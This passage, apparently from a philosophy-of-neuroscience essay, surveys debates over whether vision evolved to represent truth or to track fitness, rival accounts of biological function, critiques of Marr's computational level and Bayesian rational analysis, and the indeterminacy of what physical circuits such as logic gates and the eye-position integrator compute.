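| 0 to 25 | Red |
| 25 to 50 | Yellow |
| 50 to 75 | Blue |
| 75 to 100 | Green |

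Each band runs from the bottom of a fitness peak to the top, or the reverse, so all four colours have the same average fitness. An animal choosing between 48 units (poor) and 71 units (good) sees yellow and blue and has to guess. A strategy tuned to fitness shows green for amounts near 25 or 75 and red for amounts near 0, 50 or 100, with blue and yellow in between. The animal now sees 48 as red and 71 as green, and chooses well. But the colours don't help it estimate quantity, because its best estimate is 50 whichever colour it sees.

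The example depends on the shortage of colours. If the truth strategy had eight equal bands instead of four, 48 would fall in a band with low average fitness and 71 in a band with high average fitness. An animal that had learned which bands were good could then choose correctly, and would also know roughly how much of the resource there was.

Simulated evolution can also find such strategies without anyone designing them. Hoffman and colleagues describe can-foraging robots created by Justin Mark. A square holds from 0 to 10 cans, for which a robot earns 0, 1, 3, 6, 9, 10, 9, 6, 3, 1 or 0 points respectively. The robots see only red and green, and their genes determine which numbers of cans look red. After 500 generations, all the skilled foragers saw 0, 1, 9 and 10 cans as one colour and 2 to 8 cans as the other. Squares of the first colour are worth 0.5 points on average and squares of the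 second 6.6. Had the robots divided the range at five cans, the averages would have been 4.8 and 3.8, making colour a much poorer guide to payoff. But if the payoff always rises, or always falls, with quantity, seeing the order of the payoffs is the same as seeing the order of the amounts.

### How Bayesian models assume the answer

Hoffman and Singh also argue that the leading mathematical approach to vision takes Marr's answer for granted. Bayesian models start from the fact that many scenes could have produced the same image. They calculate the probability of a scene *s* given an image *i*:

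$$p(s \mid i) = \frac{p(i \mid s)\,p(s)}{p(i)}$$

Suppose an image shows a disc that is brighter at the top than at the bottom. A bump lit from above and a hollow lit from below would produce this image equally well. If bumps and hollows are equally common but light comes from above nine times out of ten, the probability of a bump is 90%. To settle on a single percept, the model also needs a loss function that scores how bad each possible mistake would be. For someone on a cliff path, overestimating the distance to the edge can be fatal, while underestimating it can be harmless.

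Standard Bayesian models of vision use the same list for possible percepts and possible states of the world, so the true scene is always on the list. The observer can still pick the wrong scene, for example when its prior favours light from above but the light comes from below. The loss function then measures the error as a departure from the true scene. A modeller who uses this setup has already assumed that the goal of vision is to find out what is there, and a good fit between the model and people's judgements does not test that assumption separately.

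Hoffman and Singh allow that the truth may not be on the list at all. They suggest that even objects and space may be codes for fitness that resemble nothing in the objective world. Their games do not support so broad a claim, because the simulated worlds contain amounts of food, and what evolves is a way of grouping those amounts. The Psychonomic Society commentary *Is Interface Theory a Special Case of Q-morphs or Full-blown Solipsism?* also objects that the games conflate perception with behaviour, because in them what an organism sees is equivalent to what it does. This is not quite fair to the 2010 game, where the critical realist could prefer its middle colour to its highest. But the simpler examples do leave out animals that can see the same thing and act differently on different occasions.

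### Many goals and one visual system

Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, imagine a frog whose eggs hatch only in moderately salty water. If laying eggs were its only goal, it could see very fresh and very salty pools as the same colour, since both are bad for its eggs. But if it also eats fly larvae, and the most nutritious ones live in fresh water, it needs to tell those pools apart when it is hungry. Seeing pools in four colours ordered by saltiness would serve both goals, because the frog could choose a middle colour when laying eggs and the freshest when hungry.

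Hoffman and Singh had considered animals with several goals. They saw "no principled reason" why more goals should favour truth, but left the question open until someone built detailed models. Berke and colleagues built models in which agents chose among 11 amounts of a resource, seeing each amount as either red or green. An agent had to see each amount as the same colour throughout its life, but it always knew which payoff function currently applied and could choose accordingly. The researchers called an agent's perception veridical if a single boundary separated its reds from its greens, so that the colours followed the order of the amounts. About 99% of first-generation strategies failed this test.

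With one payoff function, non-veridical perception came to dominate in 92% of simulations, much as in the earlier work. Veridical perception won in 12% of simulations with five functions, in most with 200, and in 97% with 2,000. An animal does not need thousands of goals for veridical perception to win if its goals are different enough. When two payoff functions overlapped by 10 to 11%, veridical perception won every time, and at about 50% overlap it won 91% of the time.

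These results support Marr's remark about flexibility and fit his contrast between people and flies. Berke and colleagues suggest that a dung beetle, which may have only one goal for its ball of dung, could manage with an interface. But their argument assumes that perception stays the same when goals change. They cite visual illusions in which two equal lines still look unequal after you measure them, but acknowledge that researchers disagree about how far goals can influence what we see. They also expect interfaces to return if an animal can perceive more dimensions than it has tasks, because it could devote a dimension to each task.

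Perception also counts as "veridical" here even when it conveys little. Most of the agents that evolved under 2,000 payoff functions could tell only whether an amount was in the upper or lower half of the range. That information is true, but much less detailed than Marr's description of shapes and their arrangement.

Even in these simulations, selection rewards only fitness, and accurate perception spreads because it helps agents collect more points. It is therefore misleading to treat "truth" and "fitness" as rival answers to the same question. Kidneys also contribute to fitness, and we still want to know what they do that contributes to it. Saying that vision is for fitness does not distinguish its task from a kidney's. Theories of biological function address how selection could give an organ a task at all. Marr could accept everything Hoffman and Singh say about selection and reply that,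 in animals like us, vision contributes to fitness by representing the world accurately.

### A stick in a stream

A walker wants to cross a stream and sees a straight stick poking out of the water. She could use it to steady herself. What should her visual system compute, and when has it made a mistake?

| View | What vision should compute | What counts as an error |
|---|---|---|
| Marr | The stick's true shape, length and position | Seeing a straight stick as bent |
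| Gibson | Whether she can grasp the stick and lean on it | Seeing it as within reach when it is not |
| Purposive school | The direction and distance of the dry end, to guide her hand | Information that makes her hand miss |
| Hoffman and Singh | A signal of how much fitness each action would bring | A signal that leads her to a worse action |
| Berke and colleagues | Properties that serve many goals, such as length | Failing to distinguish sticks that she needs to tell apart |

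When a walker sees a stick partly under water, refraction makes it look bent. This is an error by Marr's standard whatever she does next, but by the purposive standard it is an error if she reaches under the water and misses, and not if she takes hold of the dry end. Now suppose the stick might be a snake. If a rotten stick and a snake are both best left alone, a visual system tuned only to the choice of whether to pick the object up could make them look identical without any loss of fitness. Marr would consider this a serious failure, as would anyone who expected the walker to need firewood later.

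Whichever standard an experimenter prefers, experiments can test what the walker's brain computes, including whether it represents the part of the stick she doesn't intend to touch, but vision scientists have not settled this question. *New Approaches to 3D Vision* describes the field as at a crossroads, with some researchers moving away from the idea that the brain builds a metric three-dimensional map of its surroundings. Finding such a map would support Marr's account of what we compute. It would not show that the purpose of vision is truth, because a brain that evolved only to serve many different goals might also contain one.

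## What makes something the purpose of a brain mechanism

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Almost everyone agrees that pumping is its function and the noise is not, although every healthy heart does both and nobody designed it to do either. Whatever makes pumping the heart's function might also make finding edges, or guiding the hand, the function of a circuit in the visual cortex. Philosophers have three main accounts of what gives a part its function.

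### Selected effects, causal roles and interests

Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed the first account in the 1980s and early 1990s. On this account, a trait's function is its *selected-effect function*, the effect for which natural selection, or a similar process, favoured it in the past. Hearts exist today because animals whose hearts pumped well left more offspring than animals whose hearts pumped badly. Pumping is therefore the heart's function, and the noise it makes is a by-product.

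The philosopher Elliott Sober used a children's toy to explain the difference. Balls of several sizes fall through a series of sieves, and only the smallest, which all happen to be green, reach the bottom. They get through because of their size, not their colour, since a small red ball would also get through and a large green one would not. The heart's noise is like the balls' colour in that it accompanies the trait that was selected but is not the reason for the selection.

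This account explains how a part can have a function it fails to perform. A heart in ventricular fibrillation quivers and pumps almost no blood, but its function is still to pump because of what hearts did in the animal's ancestors. A computational theory needs a standard that still applies when the mechanism fails, because the task determines what counts as an error.

To establish a selected-effect function directly, biologists would need to know which variants of a trait reproduced more, and why. In living populations they can sometimes alter a trait and count the offspring, but for extinct ancestors they have to compare related species and fossils. In 1628, more than two centuries before Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, William Harvey inferred without any such evidence that the heart circulates blood. He supposed that the heart expels half an ounce of blood at each beat and beats a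 thousand times in half an hour. That makes 500 ounces, much more than a body contains, so the same blood must keep returning to the heart.

Functions could still depend on selection despite Harvey's success, because the evidence for a fact can differ from what makes it a fact. A hollow in the mud is a footprint only if a foot made it, but a tracker can recognise one from its shape. Similarly, neural circuitry can be good evidence of past selection, since an elaborate circuit that uses a lot of energy probably survived because it did something useful.

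On the selected-effect account, a mechanism's circuitry alone does not determine its purpose, because an identical mechanism could in principle arise by chance. Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and, by coincidence, assembling an exact physical copy of a man. The copy's heart would pump, but it would have no selected-effect function because the copy would have no ancestors. Millikan accepts this consequence, which many people find hard to believe.

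In 1975, Robert Cummins proposed an account of function that doesn't depend on history. A part's *causal-role function* is what it contributes to some capacity of the larger system that an investigator wants to explain. If the capacity is delivering oxygen to the tissues, the heart contributes by pumping, and the swamp creature's heart does the same. Physiologists gather evidence for such functions from experiments on living systems, in which they trace connections, stimulate a part, or stop it and see what fails. Once someone has chosen a capacity, present-day circuitry and facts about the body and its surroundings could be enough to identify a part's function.

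The difficulty is choosing which capacity to explain. A leaking heart valve makes a distinctive sound, so if we want to explain how the body can reveal the leak to someone with a stethoscope, making a noise is one of the heart's causal-role functions. Cummins thought such an analysis is worth giving only to the extent that the parts do simpler things than the whole and are organised in a complicated way. This rules out many trivial functions, but it still leaves the retina with several. The retina helps us recognise shapes and also sends signals about light levels that set the body's daily clock, and both capacities are complicated enough to be worth analysing.

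Carl Craver, one of the new mechanists, accepts that investigators' interests determine the choice. In papers from 2001 and 2013 he argued that functions in neuroscience depend partly on the perspective of whoever is describing the mechanism. Our interests don't affect what causes what, but they do affect which phenomenon we explain, and therefore which causes belong to its mechanism. On this view pumping is the heart's function for people who study circulation, and making a noise can be its function for a cardiologist with a stethoscope. A claim about function needs the same evidence as on Cummins's view, plus a statement of what the investigator wants to know. Experiments can still show that an interest is misplaced, for example if someone wants to know how the heart produces thoughts.

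Shagrir and Bechtel give an example that helps separate these views. When a nerve cell fires, the voltage across its membrane changes, and the concentration of sodium inside it rises briefly. Physiologists can measure both, but they treat only the voltage change as the phenomenon to explain. Craver could say that this is because they are interested in signalling. Shagrir and Bechtel think we identify which regularities need explaining by looking at the task the mechanism has to perform, given the structure of the world. That seems right as a description of what physiologists do, but we first need to know what gives the cell the task of signalling. Millikan and Neander's answer is that nerve cells exist because signalling helped animals to survive.

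### Body heat

Metabolism is a harder case than the heart because physiologists changed their minds around 1930 about what needed explaining. They came to see heat as a waste product and turned to ATP instead. According to Shagrir and Bechtel, this led to extensive research on questions such as how oxidative metabolism could yield three ATP molecules.

The selected-effect account fits this episode well. Cells that captured more of the energy in their food as ATP could do more with the same amount of food, whereas any such process gives off some heat, whether or not the heat is useful. But the researchers used chemical evidence and did not have to work out how any ancestor lived. They found that ATP powers the work cells do, and they only needed to know that animals move and grow to see why this mattered.

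Heat is sometimes useful, however. Newborn babies have brown fat, whose cells contain a protein that lets them burn fuel without making ATP, and the heat keeps the baby warm. Producing heat is very probably a selected-effect function of brown fat, though it is a by-product of many other reactions in the body. Measuring the heat would not be enough to tell a function from a by-product. The protein is better evidence, because it would be hard to explain why cells have a way to burn fuel without making ATP unless the heat was useful. This is about as strong as physical evidence of a mechanism's purpose gets, and it still depends on our knowing that babies lose heat quickly and die if they get too cold.

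On the causal-role account, heat from any tissue has a function in keeping a mammal's body at about 37 °C but none in lifting a weight, whether or not selection ever favoured the waste heat of muscle. Craver's view gives the same results, but it also suggests that the physiologists of 1930 simply became interested in something else, when they seem to have learned that they had been wrong. Craver could reply that they had wanted all along to know how animals get the energy to do work, and that they were wrong about a cause.

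Work on mechanisms has changed scientists' descriptions of visual tasks too. Shagrir and Bechtel describe how, in 1983, Mishkin, Ungerleider and Macko identified two pathways leading out of the main visual area. They took one to determine what an object is and the other where it is. In 1995 Milner and Goodale presented evidence that the "where" pathway identifies possibilities for action. Researchers did not distinguish these components of vision before the pathways were studied. Anatomy prompted the distinction, but researchers also needed to know which abilities people and animals lost when either pathway was damaged.

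### A brain region for written words

In people who can read, a patch of cortex on the underside of the left hemisphere, called the visual word form area, responds strongly to written words. It could not have evolved for reading, even though it lies in roughly the same place in readers of different languages. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, and until the last few centuries most people could not read, so there was too little time and there were too few readers for natural selection to produce a region for that purpose.

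On the causal-role account, reading is a function of the region because the region contributes to reading, however it came to do so. Damage to the region or its connections can leave people unable to read fluently although they can still speak, understand speech and write. On Craver's view, an evolutionary biologist might describe the same patch of cortex as a shape recogniser and a reading teacher might describe it as a word recogniser, and neither would be mistaken.

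If natural selection is the only process that confers functions, the region's function must be something older, perhaps recognising the shapes of objects, and reading is a new use for it. But the definition of a selected-effect function also allows for processes similar to natural selection. The philosopher Justin Garson has argued that functions can arise within one lifetime when some connections between nerve cells persist at the expense of others because of what they do. When a child misreads "was" as "saw", she gets corrected, and connections that help her tell the words apart may then survive. Recognising words would then be the region's function in her brain, but not in the brain of someone who never learned to read.

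In 2010, Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues published evidence of such changes. They scanned 63 adults who had learned to read as children, had learned as adults or could not read. The region responded more strongly to written words in better readers, including those who had learned as adults. This shows that learning to read changes the region, but not quite that the changes persisted *because* they helped with reading. A connection that grows stronger whenever two cells fire together would do so whether or not it helped. To attribute a learned function with confidence, a researcher would need to know that success and failure at reading affected which connections lasted.

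That is still a historical fact, but it is recent, and scientists can investigate it by following children as they learn. A wiring diagram of one adult's brain might contain traces of that learning, but it would not show which corrections she received.

### Barton Anderson's demand for a history

In *Can Computational Goals Inform Theories of Vision?* (2015), the vision scientist Barton Anderson argues that researchers who follow Marr have skipped the historical part. His argument runs roughly as follows:

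1. A computational theory describes what the brain does in terms of its purpose.
2. We can meaningfully attribute a purpose to a capacity only if we understand the history that gave rise to it.
3. To find the purposes of our visual abilities, we must therefore reconstruct the fitness function on which natural selection acted.
4. We need this reconstruction to separate *natural tasks*, the abilities that natural selection shaped, from evolutionary by-products.
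5. A Bayesian model that makes a behaviour look rational does not separate them.

Anderson's by-products include *spandrels*, a term that Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin borrowed from architecture in 1979. When builders set a dome on rounded arches, triangular spaces remain between the arches. The mosaics in these spaces at St Mark's in Venice fit so well that a visitor might think the architect wanted the spaces for the mosaics. Anderson also includes *exaptations*, traits that now serve a different use from the one selection first favoured. Feathers, for example, probably kept dinosaurs warm before any animal flew with them. But an exaptation need not remain a by-product. Selection has since reshaped feathers for flight, so flying is now one of their selected-effect functions.

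The claim about Bayesian models is the most convincing part of the argument. People see depth in photographs, and a modeller could explain this by showing that the depth they see is the most probable interpretation of the shading. Our ancestors didn't need to interpret photographs, and the ability is a by-product of seeing real scenes. But the model's equations would be the same if interpreting photographs had been a natural task.

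The claim that a computational theory describes a purpose is also right if the theory includes the task, as Marr's do, though it would be wrong if Egan's early, purely mathematical reading were correct. Four years earlier, in *The myth of computational level theory and the vacuity of rational analysis* (2011), Anderson had gone further and called computational-level theory a fiction that comes from an inappropriate programming metaphor. A programmer usually knows what a program is for before she writes it, but evolution has no such stage. The later argument is more useful to researchers because it specifies what would justify attributing a goal.

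A defender of Cummins would deny that purposes depend on history. Researchers could then explain how a circuit contributes to reading or to catching a ball without considering how it evolved. But nothing about the brain would make one of these capacities the circuit's real task. This is a problem for someone who wants to use the computational level to discover the brain's purposes, though not for someone who wants to know how people read.

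Learning is a problem for the demand to reconstruct a fitness function like the one in Hoffman and Singh's example of the tiger and the steak. Even a perfect reconstruction for our Stone Age ancestors would not include written words. If learning can confer functions, a researcher who studied only natural selection would classify the word region's response to words as a by-product and miss the function it acquired through years of schooling.

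Even for traits that natural selection shaped, Anderson's conclusion seems too strong. Neither Harvey nor the biochemists who worked on ATP reconstructed a fitness function. They did not need historical evidence because one effect was so plainly vital. The purposes of visual abilities are harder to identify. The retina's filtering, for instance, marks changes in brightness and also removes redundant information from the signal, and both effects could have helped an animal. Where several useful effects always occur together, the kind of historical evidence Anderson wants may be the only way to tell which of them natural selection favored.

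In *What if eye...?* (2025), Tiwary and colleagues simulated artificial animals whose eyes and behaviour evolved together. Animals that had to find their way through a maze evolved many simple eyes spread around the body, somewhat like an insect's compound eye. Animals that had to tell objects apart evolved sharper eyes resembling a camera. The researchers could change one demand at a time, which nobody can do with the real history of vision.

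These results show what would evolve *if* selection rewarded a given task. To infer from a camera-like eye that it evolved for object recognition, we would also need to know that other tasks do not produce similar eyes. Simulating rival tasks can help test this. But real animals have always had many tasks at once, and to learn which ones our ancestors faced, we still need evidence about where they lived and what they ate.

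Cooper and Peebles (2015) respond to Anderson by separating the "what" and "why" questions of Marr's computational level. They regard answers to "why" as more speculative, so a researcher can specify what a system computes without committing to an evolutionary explanation. This protects much research from Anderson's criticism, but it also leaves the choice of task unsupported, and Marr thought that we would not understand the computation without the "why".

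### Whether Marr assumed that the brain is optimal

Philosophers had been arguing about a related assumption since the 1980s. Kitcher (1988), in *Marr's Computational Theory of Vision*, asked what vision would have to be like for Marr's project to succeed. She and other critics thought the project depended on the optimising assumption that the brain probably performs whichever computation best solves a problem. Gould and Lewontin had attacked the same kind of reasoning in biology. Natural selection works with whatever is available, and the results can be clumsy. Gould's favourite example was the panda's "thumb", an enlarged wrist bone that works for stripping leaves from bamboo, although no engineer would start with a wrist bone.

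Daniel Gilman defended Marr, at least partly. In *Simplicity, Cognition and Adaptation* (1994), he acknowledged that critics had suggested Marr's whole approach might be wrong, not just his claims about particular mechanisms. In *Optimization and simplicity* (1996), he traced some of the confusion to differences between how Marr built his theories and how he said theories should be built. Gilman concluded that Marr's theory was not purely an optimising one.

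Marr's edge detector supports Gilman's view. Rumana, in *Explaining Mechanism-Task Fit in Neuroscience*, points out that Marr chose the Laplacian partly for its efficiency, which would not matter in an ideal edge detector with unlimited resources. The results are not ideal either. Zero-crossings miss rounded edges, where brightness changes smoothly, and they appear at glare on shiny surfaces. Engineers now tend to use other methods, such as one John Canny published in 1986.

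Shagrir and Bechtel agree that a computational explanation does not require optimality. A rule of thumb can succeed because it captures a real relation between a cue and an outcome, even if it fails in some conditions. For example, ripe fruit is often redder than unripe fruit, so an animal that picks red fruit will do better than one that picks at random. The relation between colour and ripeness explains why the animal's rule works. Rumana similarly argues that a mechanism suits a task if it satisfies the constraints on performing the task better than chance.

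This is a good answer to Kitcher, but it makes purposes harder to infer. If a circuit performed one difficult task as well as physics allows, that would be strong evidence that selection had favoured it for that task. But many circuits perform many tasks better than chance. A filter that is fairly good at finding edges may also be fairly good at compressing images, spotting movement or setting the body clock, and we can't infer from its moderate success at each which of them it is for. Marr's critics were right that optimality is a risky assumption, but without it, a fit between a mechanism and a task is weaker evidence that the task is the mechanism's purpose.

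Rumana notices a further problem with using the retina as an example. Physiologists had recorded retinal cells responding strongly to edges, and Marr relied partly on these recordings to identify edge detection as the task. He then used the task to devise a hypothetical circuit that could approximate the computation, without direct evidence that real cells were wired that way. The mechanism and the task therefore agree partly because he used each to describe the other. She recommends studying cases in which researchers can describe the two independently, such as the barn owl's ability to locate sounds. Because an owl can catch a mouse in complete darkness, we know without examining its brain that it needs to locate sounds.

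### Rational analysis

The psychologist John Anderson (not Barton Anderson) turned assumptions about optimality into a method he called *rational analysis*. In *The Adaptive Character of Thought* (1990), he proposed that a researcher should specify the goals of a cognitive system, formally model its environment, and make as few assumptions as possible about the system's limitations. The researcher then derives the optimal behaviour and compares it with what people do. If the predictions fail, she revises the assumptions and tries again.

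His best-known application was to memory. Suppose that the goal of memory is to make available the facts we are likely to need, without wasting effort on the rest. John Anderson and Lael Schooler studied how need changes with time by checking, among other things, when words recurred in New York Times headlines. The longer a word had been absent, the less likely it was to appear on a given day, approximately following a power law:

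$$\text{odds of need} \approx a\,t^{-d}$$

Here *t* is the time since the last appearance, and *a* and *d* are positive constants. If *d* is 0.5, the odds halve each time the delay quadruples. People's forgetting follows a curve of much the same form, fast at first and slower later. This striking match came from measuring the environment, not from adjusting the model to fit the memory data.

Rational analysis starts with the goal, however, and a failed prediction does not tell the researcher which of her assumptions to change. A Bayesian model gives her a lot of room. In the earlier example of the shaded disc, the probability of a bump was 90%, so someone who reports a hollow seems irrational. But she might believe that light usually comes from below. Or missing a hollow might be much worse for her than missing a bump. Write *L*(hollow) for the cost of missing a hollow and *L*(bump) for the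 cost of missing a bump. Reporting a hollow is the better choice if

$$0.1 \times L(\text{hollow}) > 0.9 \times L(\text{bump})$$

that is, if missing a hollow is more than nine times as costly. *Is everyone Bayes?* (2011) sketches a proof of the general point: without constraints on prior beliefs, likelihoods and utilities, all behaviour is consistent with Bayesian rationality.

That paper was a comment on an influential critique by Matt Jones and Bradley Love, also from 2011. They objected to what they called *Bayesian Fundamentalism*, the attempt to explain behaviour entirely by showing that it is rational, with little attention to mechanisms or to measurements of the environment. They preferred a *Bayesian Enlightenment* that would combine rational models with theories of how the mind carries them out.

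Bayesian modellers mostly denied that they were fundamentalists. In *The imaginary fundamentalists* (2011), Chater, Goodman and Griffiths replied that their field already cared about algorithms, neural circuits and the structure of the environment. *Don't throw out the Bayes with the bathwater* (2011) also denies that Bayesian models reject mechanism, and argues that they should meet the same empirical standards as other models. *Enlightenment grows from fundamentals* (2011) accepts that researchers should combine the two kinds of analysis, but says the enlightened work would be largely impossible without the abstract work that Jones and Love disliked.

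These are reasonable replies to the charge of ignoring mechanisms. Measuring people's priors separately, as John Anderson and Schooler measured the headlines, also gives modellers much less freedom to make any behaviour look rational. But a model with measured priors and a known algorithm still needs a goal, so Barton Anderson's question about where the goal comes from would remain.

Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012) come closest to answering it. They deny that a match between a Bayesian model and behaviour shows that people compute the optimal solution, and they define a "teleological explanation" as an account of why natural selection might favour one mechanism over another. This aim is modest and sensible, but Barton Anderson thinks the important question is whether selection *did* favour the mechanism for that reason. Forgetting might follow the power law because our ancestors benefited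 from keeping useful facts at hand, or because the chemistry of nerve cells makes memories fade that way whether or not it is useful.

Comparing species is one way to test whether the chemistry of nerve cells alone determines how quickly memories fade. Clark's nutcracker, a North American bird, buries thousands of seeds in autumn and lives on them through the winter. It can remember where they are for months, and in laboratory tests of spatial memory it tends to do better than related birds that depend less on stored food. If chemistry alone determined how quickly memories fade, there would be no reason to expect this difference.

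## Whether the physical mechanism fixes the function computed

Arguments about what a brain circuit is for usually start from an agreed account of what it computes. But we can't directly observe which mathematical function a circuit computes. If the physical facts fit several functions equally well, even a complete description of the brain would leave us unsure which one the circuit computes, and we could hardly ask what the computation is for.

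### One gate and two functions

A logic gate is a small electronic circuit that combines signals standing for 0 and 1. Consider a gate whose output voltage is high only when both of its input voltages are high. Anyone with a voltmeter can check the first three columns of this table:

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | If high means 1 | If low means 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |
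| High | Low | Low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| Low | High | Low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| Low | Low | Low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |

A logic gate that outputs a high voltage only when both inputs are high computes AND if a high voltage means 1. If a low voltage means 1, the same gate computes OR, because its output is 1 whenever at least one input is 1. Engineers use both conventions, called positive and negative logic, and state in the data sheet which one applies. Someone without the data sheet could not determine the chosen convention by testing the gate.

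The physical facts about a system fit more than one function and do not determine which one it computes. Philosophers call this the *indeterminacy of computation*.

Anyone who knows that the gate computes AND under one labelling can work out that it computes OR when the labels are swapped, much as we can convert Celsius to Fahrenheit. Shagrir (2022), in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, describes a gate that poses a harder problem, because we have to decide which voltages count as the same signal. It has three voltage ranges: low (0 to 3 volts), medium (4 to 6) and high (7 to 10). The output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise.

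| Inputs, in either order | Output | If medium counts as low | If medium counts as high |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, high | High | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| High, medium | Medium | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| High, low | Medium | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| Medium, medium | Medium | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| Medium, low | Medium | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| Low, low | Low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |

Even when high voltage always means 1 and low voltage always means 0, an engineer who counts medium voltage as low gets an AND gate, while one who counts it as high gets an OR gate from the same device. Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir (2022), in *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy*, argue that philosophers have usually conflated the question of how to group the voltages with the question of what the groups stand for. Either question can be settled without settling the other.

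Whether medium voltage counts as 0 or 1 can determine whether a machine adds. Shagrir pairs the three-voltage gate with another, whose output is high when exactly one input is high, low when both inputs are low, and medium otherwise. Both gates receive the same two inputs, and their outputs form a two-digit binary number. If both inputs are high, the first gate's output is high and the second's is medium. An engineer who counts medium as 0 reads this as 10, which is two in binary, so the machine has correctly added 1 and 1. An engineer who counts medium as 1 reads it as 11, or three. On her reading, both gates compute OR, so the machine is not an adder.

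Hilary Putnam and John Searle had made a much bolder claim, that almost any physical object runs almost any program. A wall, for example, would run any program whose steps we could pair with the wall's successive states. Critics answered that such pairings ignore what causes what. Shagrir's gates do not depend on such pairings, because each grouping puts neighbouring voltages together, follows the same rule on every occasion, and respects the way the inputs cause the output. Shagrir claims only that some systems compute several functions at once, which is much harder to deny.

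### What could settle the grouping

Joe Dewhurst and Dimitri Coelho Mollo, two philosophers who want to describe computation without mentioning meanings, think the gate computes the three-valued function in the first two columns of the table above, and that AND and OR are further descriptions that people may find useful. On this view, the mechanism fixes the function, because experiments can establish how every combination of inputs affects the output.

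Shagrir objects that this makes it too hard for two systems to compute the same thing. Suppose a factory makes sensors that all work by computing AND, and someone discovers that half of them have a third voltage range. By Coelho Mollo's standard, the two halves compute different functions, even if the extra range makes no difference to how the sensors work as sensors. Coelho Mollo accepts this result. Dewhurst concedes that, at the extreme, there might be no two computationally equivalent systems, since no two are physically identical.

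If every physical difference between two systems meant that they computed different functions, no two people's retinas would compute the same function, because no two retinas are identical. Yet vision scientists want to say that they do. Marr's explanation of edge detection, for example, does not depend on whether someone could describe the same tissue in more detail. Dewhurst and Coelho Mollo are right that the physical facts fix *a* function, but it may not be the one that explains what the system can do.

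Piccinini accepts that a gate may compute AND in one setting and OR in another, but thinks that its immediate surroundings determine which one it computes. In an animal, those surroundings need only extend to the sensory receptors and muscle fibres. Suppose that the three-voltage gate drives a robotic arm, which moves when the output is high and stays still when it is medium or low. Medium and low outputs have the same effect on the arm, so the gate computes AND.

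But suppose a medium output moves the arm a little. We then have to decide whether a small movement counts as a movement, which is the same problem we had with the voltages. We could look further out and find that only large movements reach the apples on a tree, but small movements might turn out to reach small apples. Shagrir claims that nobody has yet shown how a fact about the surroundings would end this regress, but does not claim to have proved that none could. Some philosophers who share Piccinini's aims now appeal to functions that involve the animal's wider environment.

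Shagrir thinks the grouping depends on what the voltages represent. If medium and high outputs both stand for oranges, and low outputs for apples, the gate computes OR, because OR explains how the system sorts fruit. He accepts that there may be no fact about which function a system computes if nothing inside it represents anything (*In defense of the semantic view of computation*, 2018).

Egan thinks we can do without meanings here. She and Shagrir disagree about a gate attached to an arm with two pressure sensors, one on each side of its grasping surface. Shagrir used a gate whose output is high when either input is high, but the example also works with the two-voltage gate we began with. If we wire that gate so that contact produces a high voltage and a high output moves the arm, the arm moves only when something touches both sides, and we would explain this by saying that the gate computes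 AND. If we rewire it so that contact produces a low voltage and a low output moves the arm, the arm moves when something touches either side, and we would explain this by saying that the same gate computes OR.

Shagrir thinks that what the voltages represent determines which function the device computes. In her *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, Egan answers that ordinary causes determine it. She argues that once we have specified how the device behaves under different input voltages, its computational description is no longer indeterminate.

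Egan seems right about the arm. Someone with a diagram of the whole robot, including its sensors and motor, could predict when the arm would move without mentioning what any voltage means. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to infer functions from mechanisms, provided the diagram covers enough of the body. But her reply is about labels and doesn't discuss the three-voltage gate. A full causal account of that case would include the small movements but leave open whether they count as part of the function computed.

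Physiologists face the same choice. Suppose a nerve cell fires 5 times a second at rest, 20 times in dim light and 60 times in bright light. A physiologist could interpret the rate of 20 as a weak "yes" or a noisy "no". She could find out which rates make a difference to other cells, and eventually to the muscles. But at some point she has to decide which differences in behaviour matter, and for that she needs some idea of what the animal has to do. She is then using a rough assumption about the animal's goal to work out the function computed, though she might have hoped to establish the function first and the goal afterwards.

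### The integrator that moves the eyes

The brainstem network that integrates velocity is a real case of this. If you turn your head to the left while reading a sign, your eyes turn to the right at the same speed, which keeps the sign steady on your retinas. Canals in the inner ear signal how fast your head is turning. But the motor neurons that drive the eye muscles need two commands, one for how fast the eyes should move and one for where they should stay.

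David Robinson, a pioneer of research on eye movements, saw in 1968 what this implied. Cells in the vestibular nuclei, which receive signals from the canals, fire in proportion to the head's velocity. Cells in the abducens nuclei, which drive a muscle that turns the eye outwards, fire faster the further the eye has turned. Robinson wrote that there was "without doubt" an integrator that converted one kind of signal into the other. If *v* is the eye's velocity and *E* its position, then

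$$E(t) = E(0) + \int_0^t v(s)\,ds$$

Suppose the eyes start out looking straight ahead. They turn right at 10 degrees per second for 0.3 seconds, then left at 5 degrees per second for 0.2 seconds. They have moved 3 degrees right and 1 degree back, so they should end up 2 degrees to the right. The velocity signal is now zero, but the position signal has to stay at 2 degrees. If the network only passed on its input, the position signal would drop to zero and the eyes would slide back to the centre.

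Shagrir points out that to reach Robinson's conclusion from the recordings and the physics of movement, we must also assume that the network's inputs and outputs stand in the same mathematical relation as the velocities and positions they encode. Neuroscientists find this assumption so natural that they seldom state it. The assumption let them work out what the network does from what the eye has to do, and then look for cells that could do it.

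Researchers also drew on physical evidence, tracing the integrator for horizontal eye movements to two small regions of the brainstem in cats, monkeys and goldfish. When Stephen Cannon and Robinson damaged these regions in monkeys, the animals could still flick their eyes to one side but could not keep them there. When the eyes are still, cells in these regions fire at a steady rate that depends on eye position. The neuroscientist Sebastian Seung modelled the cells as a network with a continuous line of stable states, one for each eye position. A velocity signal pushes the network along the line, and the network stays where it stops until the next signal arrives.

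Could a physiologist have discovered all this from the cells alone? She might have got close. If she stimulated the inputs and found that the output rose in proportion to the strength and duration of the stimulus, and then stayed up, she would probably think of an integral. But she would not measure an exact one. In darkness, even healthy people's eyes drift slowly, usually by less than a degree per second. A *leaky* integrator describes this better:

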